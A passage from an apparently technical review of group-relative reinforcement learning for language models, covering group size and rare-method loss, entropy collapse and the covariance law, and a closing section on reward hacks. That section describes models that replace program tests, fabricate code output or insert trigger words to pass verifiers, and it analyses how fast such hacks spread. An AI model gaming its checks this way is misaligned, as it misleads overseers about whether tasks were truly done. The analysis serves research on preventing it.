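| 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 0.52 |

A fall of 0.68 roughly halves the probability of a typical token, while a fall of 0.19 reduces it by 17 percent. Both measures of variety are worst with groups of 8 rollouts, a common choice, while pass@1 rises steadily with group size. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, average pass@256 also fell, from 67.3 percent with groups of 2 to about 56 percent with groups of 8 and 16. It rose again to 61.7 percent with groups of 32.

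Groups of two may have done well because the model learned less. On a problem with a 50 percent success rate, the update is multiplied on average by 0.25 with two rollouts and by about 0.46 with eight. Less learning does not explain the result for groups of 32, which reached higher accuracy than groups of eight but did less damage to rare solutions. This is the best evidence in the table that larger groups help for some other reason. That reason may be better coverage, but updates from larger groups are also less noisy, and random movement of the parameters could by itself make unusual texts less likely.

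The size of the dip is uncertain. Pass@256 fell on all six benchmarks between groups of two and groups of eight, but more than half of the fall came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, which have only 30 problems each. When Plyusov and colleagues kept groups of eight and lowered the learning rate by about a third, pass@256 rose from 64.1 to 69.2 percent, nearly as much as it recovered when they quadrupled the group size. Pass@1 also rose slightly. Either the result is very sensitive to the learning rate, or pass@256 differs by several points between training runs even with the same settings.

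The two measures also don't count methods. Pass@256 doesn't distinguish between methods, and it also dipped during training on mazes that Plyusov and colleagues scored against a single correct path. The likelihood test comes closer to doing so, but it selects unusual texts, and a text can use the standard method in unusual wording.

### Two rollouts or 512

*It Takes Two* (Wu et al., 2025) argues for groups of two rollouts, the smallest possible size. It reports that training with groups of two retains 98.1 percent of the performance of groups of 16, with an eighth of the rollouts and 21 percent of the training time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for practitioners, explains the result by likening the update to Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. One right and one wrong rollout already form such a pair,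 and larger groups mostly add redundant pairs.

Groups of two rollouts are weak on hard problems, where they often give no learning signal. A pair gives no signal when both rollouts are correct or both are wrong. At a success rate of r, this happens with probability r² + (1−r)², which is 50 percent when r is one half but 90.5 percent when r is 5 percent. The average multiplier is exactly r(1−r), the same weighting as Dr. GRPO in very large groups. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) similarly criticizes giving every question eight rollouts, since a hard question may produce no correct answer while an easy one uses more rollouts than it needs.

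A group can be large enough to improve accuracy but far too small to reliably include rare methods. Bay and Yearick calculate that 11 rollouts are enough to get 95 percent of the large-group update on a problem with a 50 percent success rate. A group needs 149 rollouts to have a 95 percent chance of including a method that appears in 2 percent of rollouts.

Liu and colleagues went much further in that direction. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been through 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning with groups of 16 and had stopped improving. They continued training it with groups of either 16 or 512.

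| Further training | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| Groups of 16 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| Groups of 512 | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |

Groups of 512 did better on all three in slightly less time, but the gains were small. Single-attempt success at the end differed by 0.33 percentage points across more than 10,000 problems. The runs also differed in more than group size. The run with groups of 512 used 128 prompts per step instead of 512, and its learning rate was about 2.8 times as high because Liu and colleagues scaled it with the square root of the number of rollouts. Larger batches also nearly doubled the speed of generation on their hardware. Both runs filtered out silent groups, and 62 percent of rollouts survived the filter with groups of 512, compared with 41 percent with groups of 16.

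Their theoretical argument is that a small group can reduce the total probability of correct answers, through a term that depends on unsampled answers and shrinks as the group grows. The term arises because their model gives sampled answers rewards that they do not centre on the group's mean. With the centred advantages of GRPO and independent scores, the change in the success rate from one update is, to first order,

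ησ[(1−r)a₊ + r a₋]

This is never negative, however small the group. The training runs also subtracted the group mean, so the theorem does not explain why larger groups helped. Less noise, fewer silent groups and the higher learning rate are plausible explanations.

Wu and colleagues found that small groups give nearly the same performance with much less computation, and Liu and colleagues found that very large groups can raise single-attempt accuracy a little further. These results do not conflict, since both are consistent with accuracy rising slowly with group size, as pass@1 does in the Qwen sweep. Plyusov and colleagues suggest that the peak in the tail-miss probability reconciles the two papers' recommendations, because small groups preserve rare solutions by inactivity and large groups preserve them by coverage. The peak does describe how both could avoid the worst losses. However,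 Liu and colleagues did not test sizes between 16 and 512, and their comparison of the two settings measures accuracy, not the survival of rare methods.

### Depletion and extinction

A softmax share never reaches zero, so a "lost" method becomes rare but, unlike a lost allele, does not disappear. Lochab and colleagues call the loss irreversible, but by their own proof the expected wait for a sample is about 1/(Gt) groups. For a share t of 0.1 percent and groups of G = 8 answers, that is 125 groups. A training run that passes through its data ten times samples only ten groups per prompt, so the method would probably not reappear during the run. Someone who drew 3,000 answers to the prompt from the model would still expect to see it three times.

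In the earlier example, under the logit-gradient law, the rare method's share falls from 2 percent to about 0.17 percent as accuracy rises from 50 to 97 percent. A set of 256 samples would still include the method 36 percent of the time.

Sampling at a higher temperature would bring the rare method back faster, but it would also bring back mistakes. Temperature T raises each variant's share to the power 1/T and then rescales the shares to add up to one. If one could apply a temperature of 1.5 to whole variants, the rare method would recover to 1.2 percent and accuracy would fall to 83 percent. Language models apply temperature to each token separately, so the exact trade-off would differ.

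In Zhou and Li's Countdown experiments, changing the sampling settings recovered some of the lost coverage, and the model could often finish a neglected route once the researchers supplied its start. More sampling also recovers some problems that a model misses with fewer attempts. Plyusov and colleagues' model, trained with groups of eight, solved 30.9 percent of AIME 2025 problems within 64 attempts and 40.8 percent within 256, close to the original model's 43.7 percent within 256. These figures don't measure whether the model solved the problems by the methods it had lost.

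There is less evidence that further training restores a depleted method. Liu and colleagues revived a model's accuracy but did not track its methods. The maze models recovered much of their early loss in pass@k as training continued, so an initial fall need not be permanent. But each maze had only one correct path, so there was no rival method to displace. Under the logit-gradient law, more training of the same kind would deplete the rare method further. A recovery would have to come from shared parameters, for example if training on other problems made the rare method more likely again. To test this directly, researchers could list the methods a model has stopped using, continue its training unchanged, and measure the probabilities of those methods at each checkpoint.

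## Entropy collapse as a result of selection

Researchers usually log policy entropy rather than track individual solution methods, because entropy is easy to compute from the model's next-token probabilities. Without a countermeasure, entropy often drops steeply early in training, which researchers call entropy collapse. Selection alone can produce such a drop, and a standard equation from evolutionary biology gives its rate.

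### The covariance law

Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, can be treated as the population average of a trait. The trait of variant i is −log pᵢ, which is large for rare variants and small for common ones, and the average weights each variant by its share pᵢ.

George Price published a general equation for such averages in 1970. If variant i has trait value fᵢ and fitness wᵢ, then

d(average of f)/dt = Cov(f, w) + average of df/dt

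The covariance and both averages use the shares as weights. The covariance is the effect of selection. The last term, called the transmission term, covers changes in the trait values themselves. It was absent from the version that Karev uses, because the traits there were fixed. Here the trait changes whenever the share does, but the changes cancel:

Σ pᵢ · d(−log pᵢ)/dt = −Σ pᵢ · (1/pᵢ) · dpᵢ/dt = −Σ dpᵢ/dt = 0

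The last sum is zero because the shares always add up to one. Under the replicator law, fitness is ηAᵢ, so

dH/dt = −η Cov(log p, A)

Entropy falls when the common variants have the higher advantages and rises when the rare ones do.

For any softmax model, the same argument gives dH/dt = −Cov(log p, dz/dt), where z is the vector of scores. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), a paper on training agents, proves an equivalent formula. Under the logit-gradient law, and with advantages that average zero as in GRPO, each score rises at the rate ηpᵢAᵢ. The result is

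dH/dt = −η Cov(log p, pA)

Each advantage now counts in proportion to the variant's share, so rewarding a rare variant does less to raise entropy.

### When entropy falls and when it rises

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 80 percent of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise. GRPO assigns advantages of +0.5 to the right answer and −2 to the wrong one, and entropy falls. If the model is right only 20 percent of the time, the advantages are +2 and −0.5, and entropy rises at first. It peaks at 0.69 nats, when the two answers are equally common, and then falls.

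| | Starting entropy | Initial change, replicator law | Initial change, logit-gradient law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer 80%, one mistake 20% | 0.50 | −0.55η | −0.18η |
| Right answer 20%, one mistake 80% | 0.50 | +0.55η | +0.18η |
| Right answer 20%, ten mistakes 8% each | 2.34 | −0.37η | −0.06η |

In the last case, entropy falls from the start even though the model is wrong four times out of five, because the right answer is already more common than any single mistake. Entropy would rise only if the right answer's share were below one in eleven, making it rarer than each mistake. When mistakes are scattered, entropy therefore normally falls as the model learns.

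The fall does not show what kind of variety the model has lost. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split the entropy of whole answers into three parts:

H = h(r) + r H₊ + (1−r) H₋

Here r is the success rate, h(r) is the entropy of the right-or-wrong outcome, and H₊ and H₋ are the entropies among right and wrong answers. The same formula works for variants. In the earlier example with three correct methods and ten mistakes, entropy over variants starts at 2.36. When accuracy has risen from 50 to 97 percent, entropy has fallen to about 1.2 under the replicator law and 0.5 under the logit-gradient law. The replicator law leaves the split between correct methods unchanged, so about 60 percent of the fall under the logit-gradient law would have happened even if no correct method had displaced another.

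### The entropy mechanism of 2025

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents both covariance formulas and credits the replicator form to Jiacai Liu. It also reports token entropy for 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics and code with no KL penalty and with silent groups filtered out. On average, 73 percent of the entropy loss and 76 percent of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose entropy dropped from about 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly within 50 steps.

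To test the covariance law, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with plain policy gradients and treated each whole answer as a variant. The covariance within groups stayed positive and followed a similar curve during training to the drop in entropy per step. It was larger on easy problems, where the model's most likely answers are usually right.

Their best-known result is a formula that relates benchmark accuracy R to token entropy H:

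R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. Accuracy rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero. Cui and colleagues concluded that training trades entropy for reward and must stall when entropy runs out. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. GRPO, RLOO and a third algorithm, PRIME, gave the same curve.

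The formula is useful for forecasting, but a good fit is weak evidence of a trade-off between entropy and accuracy. Both change quickly at first and then level off, so many simple curves would fit the relationship between them. For example, if entropy starts at 0.25, exp(H) differs from a straight line by at most about 3 percent of its range. Cui and colleagues doubted that the pattern was universal, because other groups had seen different entropy curves with other models or data.

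The covariance law does not imply this ceiling either. In the one-prompt model, entropy over variants reaches zero when a single correct variant has all the probability, and accuracy is then 100 percent. A lower ceiling must come from something outside that model, such as training problems that the policy never solves or test problems that differ from the training problems.

Cui and colleagues also raised the ceiling by restricting updates on a small number of tokens. At the first training step, the 0.02 percent of tokens that contributed most to the covariance had an average contribution of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Their Clip-Cov method drops the gradients of a few high-covariance tokens, while KL-Cov penalises changes to the probabilities of the highest-ranked tokens. In a 32-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 45.8 percent with GRPO, 50.3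 percent with Clip-Cov and 52.2 percent with KL-Cov. The ceiling therefore depends on the training procedure as well as on the model and data. Among runs with such interventions, they found no relationship between the level of entropy and performance.

Later results with Clip-Cov have been mixed. In the agent training described in *What Broke & Why*, it kept entropy fairly steady, with a slow decline from about 0.73 to 0.64. When Yu and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8 to 0.2 percent within 400 steps, as answers grew to the length limit and stopped giving a final result in the required format.

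### Which tokens drive the fall

The covariance law also applies to a single position in an answer, where the possible next tokens are the variants. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, used it to estimate the effect of updating one sampled token. For a token with probability p at a position with entropy H, the change in entropy is approximately proportional to

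−A p(1−p)(log p + H)

Whether an update raises or lowers entropy depends on the sign of the advantage and on whether the sampled token's probability p is above or below e^(−H), where H is the entropy at that position. When H is 0.25, this threshold is 78 percent.

| | Probability above e^(−H) | Probability below e^(−H) |
|---|---|---|
| Token in a right answer | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Token in a wrong answer | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

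Hao and colleagues compared this estimate with the covariance estimate of Cui and colleagues on three Qwen models. Their estimate had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.72 with the true entropy changes, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the older one. They attribute the older estimate's poor result to its assumption that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch. The newer estimate is still far from exact, since its ordinary correlation with the true changes was about 0.4. Like the older one, it assumes that each token has its own score.

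Yu and colleagues avoided that assumption by measuring how the scores changed between saved checkpoints. The covariance of those changes with log p predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error in size of 12.7 percent. This strongly confirms the general formula, but the formula is nearly a mathematical identity for small changes and doesn't explain why the scores changed. The 2025 account's covariance law still holds, but its shortcut of using advantages in place of measured score changes is unreliable for individual tokens, because shared parameters also affect how the scores change.

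Experiments that alter the updates give more direct evidence about the cause. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B while ignoring either the tokens with negative advantages or those with positive advantages. Entropy ended at 0.015 when they ignored the negative ones and at 0.88 when they ignored the positive ones, compared with 0.018 under ordinary GRPO.

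This fits the frequency dependence derived earlier, since rewards for right answers mostly strengthen tokens that are already common. Penalties for wrong answers also fall mostly on common tokens, but they shift probability towards the alternatives. Xu and colleagues added up the estimated entropy changes for all tokens and found that the decreases outweighed the increases, especially in the first 50 steps. The collapse was much the same with only one update per batch of rollouts, where clipping has no effect, so clipping is not necessary for collapse.

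### Why DAPO raised the upper clip

Clipping can still speed up or slow the collapse. The usual limit, a 20 percent rise above a token's probability at sampling, restricts rare tokens but not very common ones. *DAPO* reports that the tokens this limit clipped had an average probability below 0.2.

In evolutionary terms, clipping caps the growth rate of rare types. The limit resets with each batch of rollouts, so a token whose probability always rose by the maximum would need 22 batches to go from 1 to 50 percent. DAPO raised the upper threshold from 20 to 28 percent, which shortens this to 16 batches. These limits are rough, because updates for other tokens can still change the token's probability.

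DAPO raised the upper threshold to 28 percent but left the lower one at 20, and the difference between the two may matter more than the higher cap. Under the standard thresholds of 20 percent in both directions, a rare token that rises by the maximum in one batch and falls by the maximum in another ends with 96 percent of its original probability. Under DAPO's thresholds, it rises by 28 percent and falls by 20, ending with 102.4 percent.

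Jin and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation:

| Upper and lower thresholds | Final entropy | Average accuracy, five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| 28% and 20% | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| 20% and 28% | 0.016 | 43.9% |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% |

Removing clipping raised entropy only a little, while DAPO's uneven thresholds raised it above its starting level. Accuracy hardly changed. In DAPO's own experiments, which added changes cumulatively, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 36 to 38 percent when the higher threshold was added. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also used the higher threshold, in a much longer training run, and reports that it helped retain entropy. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, however, the higher threshold helped at first, but training later became unstable and performance declined.

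### Does entropy predict accuracy?

Jin and colleagues found that a model did not need to lose its entropy to become more accurate. They added an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its value before training. Average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks reached 45.4 percent, compared with 45.0 percent for GRPO, under which entropy almost vanished. This small difference could be noise.

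Low entropy did not guarantee high accuracy either. The run that ignored positive advantages and the run that ignored negative ones differed about sixtyfold in final entropy, but their accuracies were 42.7 and 42.3 percent. The rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding test to +0.63 on an instruction-following test, and was between −0.15 and +0.42 on the five mathematics benchmarks. Under the formula of Cui and colleagues, one would expect strong negative correlations on every benchmark.

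These results undermine the idea that a given loss of entropy always yields the same gain in accuracy. They do not refute the curve as a description of training runs without entropy controls, which are the runs Cui and colleagues fitted it to. Chen and colleagues describe the evidence on cause and effect as conflicting, and cite work that improved performance by directly training models to have lower entropy.

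Yu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training two Qwen2.5 models with six algorithms each. One of these, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the larger model solved 71.0 percent of MATH-500 problems, almost the same as with GRPO (71.8 percent). Wrong answers also had higher token entropy than right answers to the same questions in all 12 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in ten. So a model can lower its average entropy by making fewer mistakes.

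### When entropy and diversity part

Yu and colleagues also grouped correct answers by solution strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies, exp(H₊), before and after training. After training, this number was between 84 and 99.9 percent of its initial value. In the example with three correct methods, as accuracy rises from 50 to 75 percent, it would fall to 82 percent of its initial value under the logit-gradient law and stay the same under the replicator law. Most of the measured values lie between these two predictions, but we can't tell from this comparison which law applies, because the shares in the example are invented and the real problems vary.

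Token entropy tracked the retention of strategies poorly. GTPO kept at least 84 percent of the effective strategies with almost no token entropy, while DAPO, with its higher clipping limit, kept slightly fewer than GRPO in both models. Models that kept more strategies tended to have a higher pass@64, but there were only five or six trained models of each size, each trained once.

Much of the mismatch arises because losing a whole solution method barely changes average token entropy. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens with an average entropy of 0.3 nats, for a total of 150. Choosing between two equally likely methods contributes only log 2, or 0.69 nats, to that total. If the model drops one method but varies its wording as much as before, its average token entropy falls by only 0.0014 nats. That change would be too small to see on a training chart, but easier to see at the few positions where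 the solution can branch, such as the openings that narrowed in the Countdown experiments. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* similarly attributes the benefits of this kind of training to a minority of high-entropy tokens.

An image generator's outputs can become less varied even when its entropy stays constant. A flow model turns random noise into a picture over many steps. When researchers train one with a version of GRPO, each step computes an average next image and adds random noise of a preset strength. The step's entropy depends only on that strength, which training does not change. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* that the pictures still became more alike, because training had moved the averages so that different sequences of noise led to similar faces or rooms.

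The covariance law still makes sense for the shares of different kinds of picture. It fails for the entropy of the steps, which selection cannot affect because the trainer cannot change the noise. Tan and colleagues instead measured "perceptual entropy", the variation in the features that an image-recognition network extracts, and found a curve of the same form as Cui and colleagues had. That result supports the link between selection and lost variety more than it supports using policy entropy to measure the loss.

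Agents can show another kind of collapse. Wang, Gui and colleagues, in *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe agents whose reasoning remains varied but no longer depends on the task. If X is the input and Z the reasoning text, the total entropy of the text is

H(Z) = H(Z|X) + I(X;Z)

The first term, H(Z|X), is the variation among responses to the same input. The second, the mutual information I(X;Z), measures how much can be inferred about the input from the text. In this collapse, H(Z|X) stays high while I(X;Z) falls. Wang and colleagues test for it by trying to identify the input from the reasoning text, and their success rate drops towards chance.

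Population geneticists make a similar distinction between variation within populations and differences between them. Each prompt here is like a population that keeps its internal variety while becoming indistinguishable from the others. Wang and colleagues trace the problem to inputs on which rewards vary little. The task signal is weak on these inputs, so the KL penalty and entropy bonus, which do not depend on the task, dominate the update. Because selection for correct answers is already too weak, raising entropy further could worsen the problem.

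### Variety lost before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning may not be where a model loses most of its variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed several versions of Olmo 3 7B, whose developers published checkpoints from each training stage. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million reasoning texts written by two other models. The Instruct version continued from Think's supervised stage with data from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and used sentence embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning on average.

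| Change, as a share of the base model's diversity | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% | – |
| Preference training | −4% | −23% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% | −7% |
| Diversity retained at the end | 38% | 34% | 93% |

These figures seriously weaken the case for blaming group-relative training for the uniformity of finished models. The large loss in Think resembles a founder effect in biology, in which a new population has little variety because it descends from a few individuals. Here the founders are the two models that wrote the training texts. Fine-tuning Instruct on more varied sources restored a median of 40 percent of the lost diversity.

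The measurements again show that diversity in wording and diversity in meaning can change in opposite directions. On creative writing, Think's lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

The small average change during reinforcement learning does not show that selection is harmless, because many of the 15 tasks, such as creative writing, had no direct reward in training. Selection for correct answers is more relevant on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. There, reinforcement learning reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37 percent of the base model's. Think had less diversity to lose when reinforcement learning began. The RL-Zero models got 49 to 61 percent of GSM8K problems right at the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model. With so little improvement in accuracy, one would expect little narrowing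 on that benchmark.

The averages also mix wrong answers with right ones. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, only 38 percent of the lost diversity came from narrowing among correct answers, compared with 83 percent on a test of following instructions. Karouzos and colleagues also removed Think's reasoning texts before measuring diversity, so they could not detect a loss of methods that appeared only in those texts. Zhou and Li found that the opening calculations of OLMo-3 models narrowed only modestly during reinforcement learning. For these models, at least, earlier training seems to have determined much of the variety left for selection to act on.

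## How reward hacks spread and take over

The kinds of answer that compete during training can include reward hacks, which earn the reward without doing the intended task, for example by replacing the tests meant to check a program. The trainer treats a hack that passes the same as any other successful rollout, so the laws of selection apply to it.

### A hack against honest work

Suppose a model uses a hack in a share x of its rollouts, and the hack always passes. The other rollouts are honest attempts, which pass with probability h. The overall pass rate is m = x + (1−x)h, and the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(m(1−m)). On average, the hack's advantage exceeds that of honest work by

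(1 − h)/σ

For a hack with a share of 0.1 percent, this gap is 4.3 if honest attempts pass 5 percent of the time, but 0.33 if they pass 90 percent. Hacks should therefore spread fastest on problems the model can rarely solve honestly.

These figures assume very large groups. In a group of G rollouts, a lone success has the largest possible advantage, √(G−1), which is 2.65 with eight rollouts and 7.9 with 64. Averaged over the possible results of the other seven rollouts, a hack in a group of eight has an advantage of about 2.3 when h is 5 percent and 0.23 when h is 90 percent. Both values are lower than in a very large group, but the advantage is still ten times as large on the hard problem.

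The model is pessimistic in treating honest work as a single variant with a fixed success rate, because this means training can't make honest attempts better. Suppose instead that all the honest attempts that pass use one correct method, which training can make more common. On the hard problem, this method starts with 5 percent of the rollouts and the hack with 0.1 percent, and both always pass. The replicator law preserves the ratio between them, so the hack ends with about 2 percent of the rollouts. Under the logit-gradient law, the correct method displaces the hack because it starts out more common.

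A hack that takes over must therefore have some advantage that a correct solution lacks. The most likely advantage is that the same few lines that disable the tests can pass on every problem, whereas a correct program solves only one. All prompts share the model's parameters, so each problem on which the hack succeeds can make it more likely on the others. Solving hard problems honestly depends more on luck, because each needs its own solution, so the model with a fixed h approximates that case reasonably well.

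### How long a rare hack takes to spread

While the hack is rare, the replicator law makes its share grow at a constant relative rate. Each halving of the starting share adds one doubling time to the wait, so the time to take off grows as log(1/x). Under the logit-gradient law, the relative growth rate is itself proportional to x, and the time grows as 1/x. With h fixed at 5 percent, large groups and a single score for the choice between hacking and honest work, the time for the hack to reach half of all rollouts is:

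| Hack's starting share | Replicator law | Logit-gradient law |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0/η | 6.0/η |
| 1% | 1.7/η | 32/η |
| 0.1% | 2.3/η | 244/η |

The learning rate η has a different meaning in each law, so times are comparable only within a column. Reducing the hack's starting share from 10 to 0.1 percent roughly doubles the time under the replicator law and multiplies it by about 40 under the logit-gradient law. If the logit-gradient law is right, a rare enough hack may not emerge before an ordinary training run ends.

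### The chance of taking over

Kimura's formula can also estimate the chance that a rare hack takes over instead of dying out. For a haploid Wright–Fisher population, in the form used by *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance*, the probability is

(1 − e^(−2Nₑsx)) / (1 − e^(−2Nₑs))

The exponents here are twice those in the earlier version of the formula, which described a population that replaces one cell at a time and so drifts twice as fast per generation. With groups of eight and a learning rate of 0.05, the effective population size Nₑ is 3,200. The fitness advantage s is the learning rate times the gap in advantage, or 0.216 on the hard problem and 0.017 on the easy one. A hack that starts at 0.1 percent has about a 75 percent chance of taking over on the hard problem and a 10 percent chance on the easy one. With no fitness advantage,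 its chance would be 0.1 percent.

This calculation assumes that the trainer updates shares directly, as in the replicator law, and that selection stays constant. Selection is not constant under the logit-gradient law, because a rare hack has hardly any growth advantage. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* notes that this kind of frequency dependence makes fixation less likely and slower. *From Bad to Good* points out that Kimura's formula also assumes that the mutant lineage does not change on its way to fixation or loss. A model, however, may improve its hack during training.

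The formula is a poor fit for a hack that always passes for a deeper reason too, because such a hack can never lose share in this model if honest work is a single variant. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so a group without the hack leaves the hack's share unchanged. In a group with the hack, the hack's advantage is positive or, when every rollout passes, zero. Chance therefore affects only how soon the hack spreads. The 75 and 10 percent figures come from adding Wright–Fisher noise that the model doesn't contain. A hack could still lose share if honest solutions competed as separate variants, or if updates for other prompts happened to make it less likely.

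### Verifiers that err at random

Most verifiers make some mistakes that have nothing to do with hacking. Rad and colleagues studied a verifier that passes each right answer with one fixed probability, the true-positive rate, and each wrong answer with another, the false-positive rate. Its quality depends on the difference:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The average advantage of right answers over wrong ones is J/σ, where σ is now the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls, though more slowly than with a perfect verifier. If J is zero, training does not select for accuracy, and if J is negative, training makes the model worse. With a KL penalty, the share of wrong answers instead settles between zero and one, below the reference model's share when J is positive and above it when J is negative.

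Rad and colleagues tested this theory with a range of verifiers, including the chance-level and slightly misleading ones described earlier. Qwen2.5-3B started at 12.8 percent accuracy. The table shows its average accuracy over five runs after two passes through the training data, and J/σ at the starting accuracy. The last column corrects J/σ for groups of eight by multiplying it by the average standard deviation in such groups and dividing by σ.

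| False positives | False negatives | J | Final accuracy | J/σ at the start | Corrected for groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | 1.56 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | 1.54 | 1.38 |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% | 2.99 | 2.26 |

The sign of J predicts the direction in every case, but J alone does not determine the speed. Of the two verifiers with J = 0.3, the one whose only errors were rejecting right answers did better than the one whose only errors were accepting wrong answers, as J/σ predicts. Accepting 70 percent of wrong answers makes most rollouts pass, which raises σ and leaves right answers with a smaller advantage.

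The uncorrected J/σ also wrongly rates the false-negative verifier level with the one at J = 0.7, although the model gained 3.2 points with the first and 5.8 with the second. The error comes from silent groups. When the verifier rejects 70 percent of right answers, only about 4 percent of rollouts pass at first, so 73 percent of groups of eight contain no success. The correction puts the verifiers in the right order, and each unit in the last column corresponds to between 3.0 and 4.3 points of improvement. This is good agreement for such a simple calculation, especially since it assigns the same starting accuracy to every problem.

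Rad and colleagues explain the difference between the two verifiers at J = 0.3 with their formulas for late training, but these formulas predict the opposite result. The share of wrong answers should eventually fall as 1/t² when there are no false negatives and as 1/t when there are some, so the verifier with only false positives should lead to fewer wrong answers. The formulas also apply only once few errors remain, and even the best of these models was still wrong almost 80 percent of the time.

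The fall to 0.16 percent is much larger than the model predicts. Judging by the gains in the other runs, a corrected value of −0.19 should have lowered the score by less than one point. Besides the zero rewards for overlong answers, a likely reason is that one bad habit can ruin the answers to every problem, while solving each problem requires separate skill.

According to Rad and colleagues, noise affects the rate of learning but not its final result, as long as J is positive. Their runs were too short to test this. *Checking the Checkers* describes mixed evidence from another study, in which researchers flipped the rewards on a fraction of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40 percent of the questions, against 75.9 percent without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 percent, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

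### Why an exploit is different

Random errors give every wrong answer the same chance of passing, while an exploit gives one kind of wrong answer a pass rate of 100 percent. J can't be used to tell these cases apart because it averages over all wrong answers in proportion to how common they are.

Suppose the only false positives come from a hack with a starting share of 0.1 percent, and honest attempts succeed 5 percent of the time. The false-positive rate is then about 0.1 percent, so J is 0.999 and the verifier looks almost perfect. When the hack makes up half of all rollouts, J is 0.49, and when it makes up 99 percent, J is about 0.01. J stays positive throughout, but true accuracy falls from 5 to 0.05 percent. The theory of Rad and colleagues allows error rates to change over time but still assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass.

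Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed the difference in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on arithmetic problems such as "332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756", using verifiers that made either random or systematic mistakes. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly affected the final result. A rule that rejected correct answers in a certain format had the same effect, since the models learned to avoid that format.

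Systematic false positives did more damage. In *Checking the Checkers*, one verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any answer containing "python". Accuracy was 64.3 percent with the first and 0.6 percent with the second, compared with 85.6 percent with a clean verifier. With the "Certainly" verifier, the model mostly put the word in front of sound reasoning, and its accuracy stopped improving. With the "python" verifier, it wrote code and made up the output instead of doing the arithmetic.

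A third verifier accepted answers that were close enough to the right number. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer passed. In almost every group, all the answers then earned the same reward, so selection stopped and accuracy levelled off. An exploit can therefore stop a model from improving without directly harming its abilities. Whether it also destroys those abilities depends on what else the model does when it hacks.

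According to *Checking the Checkers*, the loss of accuracy in these experiments followed the product of a trigger's initial frequency and its conditional advantage, which is roughly how much higher answers score with the trigger. This product is also the rate at which a variant's score rises under the logit-gradient law and its share rises under the replicator law. A trigger that worked only half the time had too small an advantage for the model to exploit.

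A verifier's mistake need not spread, even if the verifier makes it every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on the programming tasks of MBPP, whose original tests accept some wrong programs. Other runs used the same tasks with much larger sets of tests. With the original tests, the share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow in any of the three models over 400 steps, nor did it grow in a continuation to 800 steps. In the main model, accuracy on new tasks ended only 0.2 points lower with the original tests than with the larger sets.

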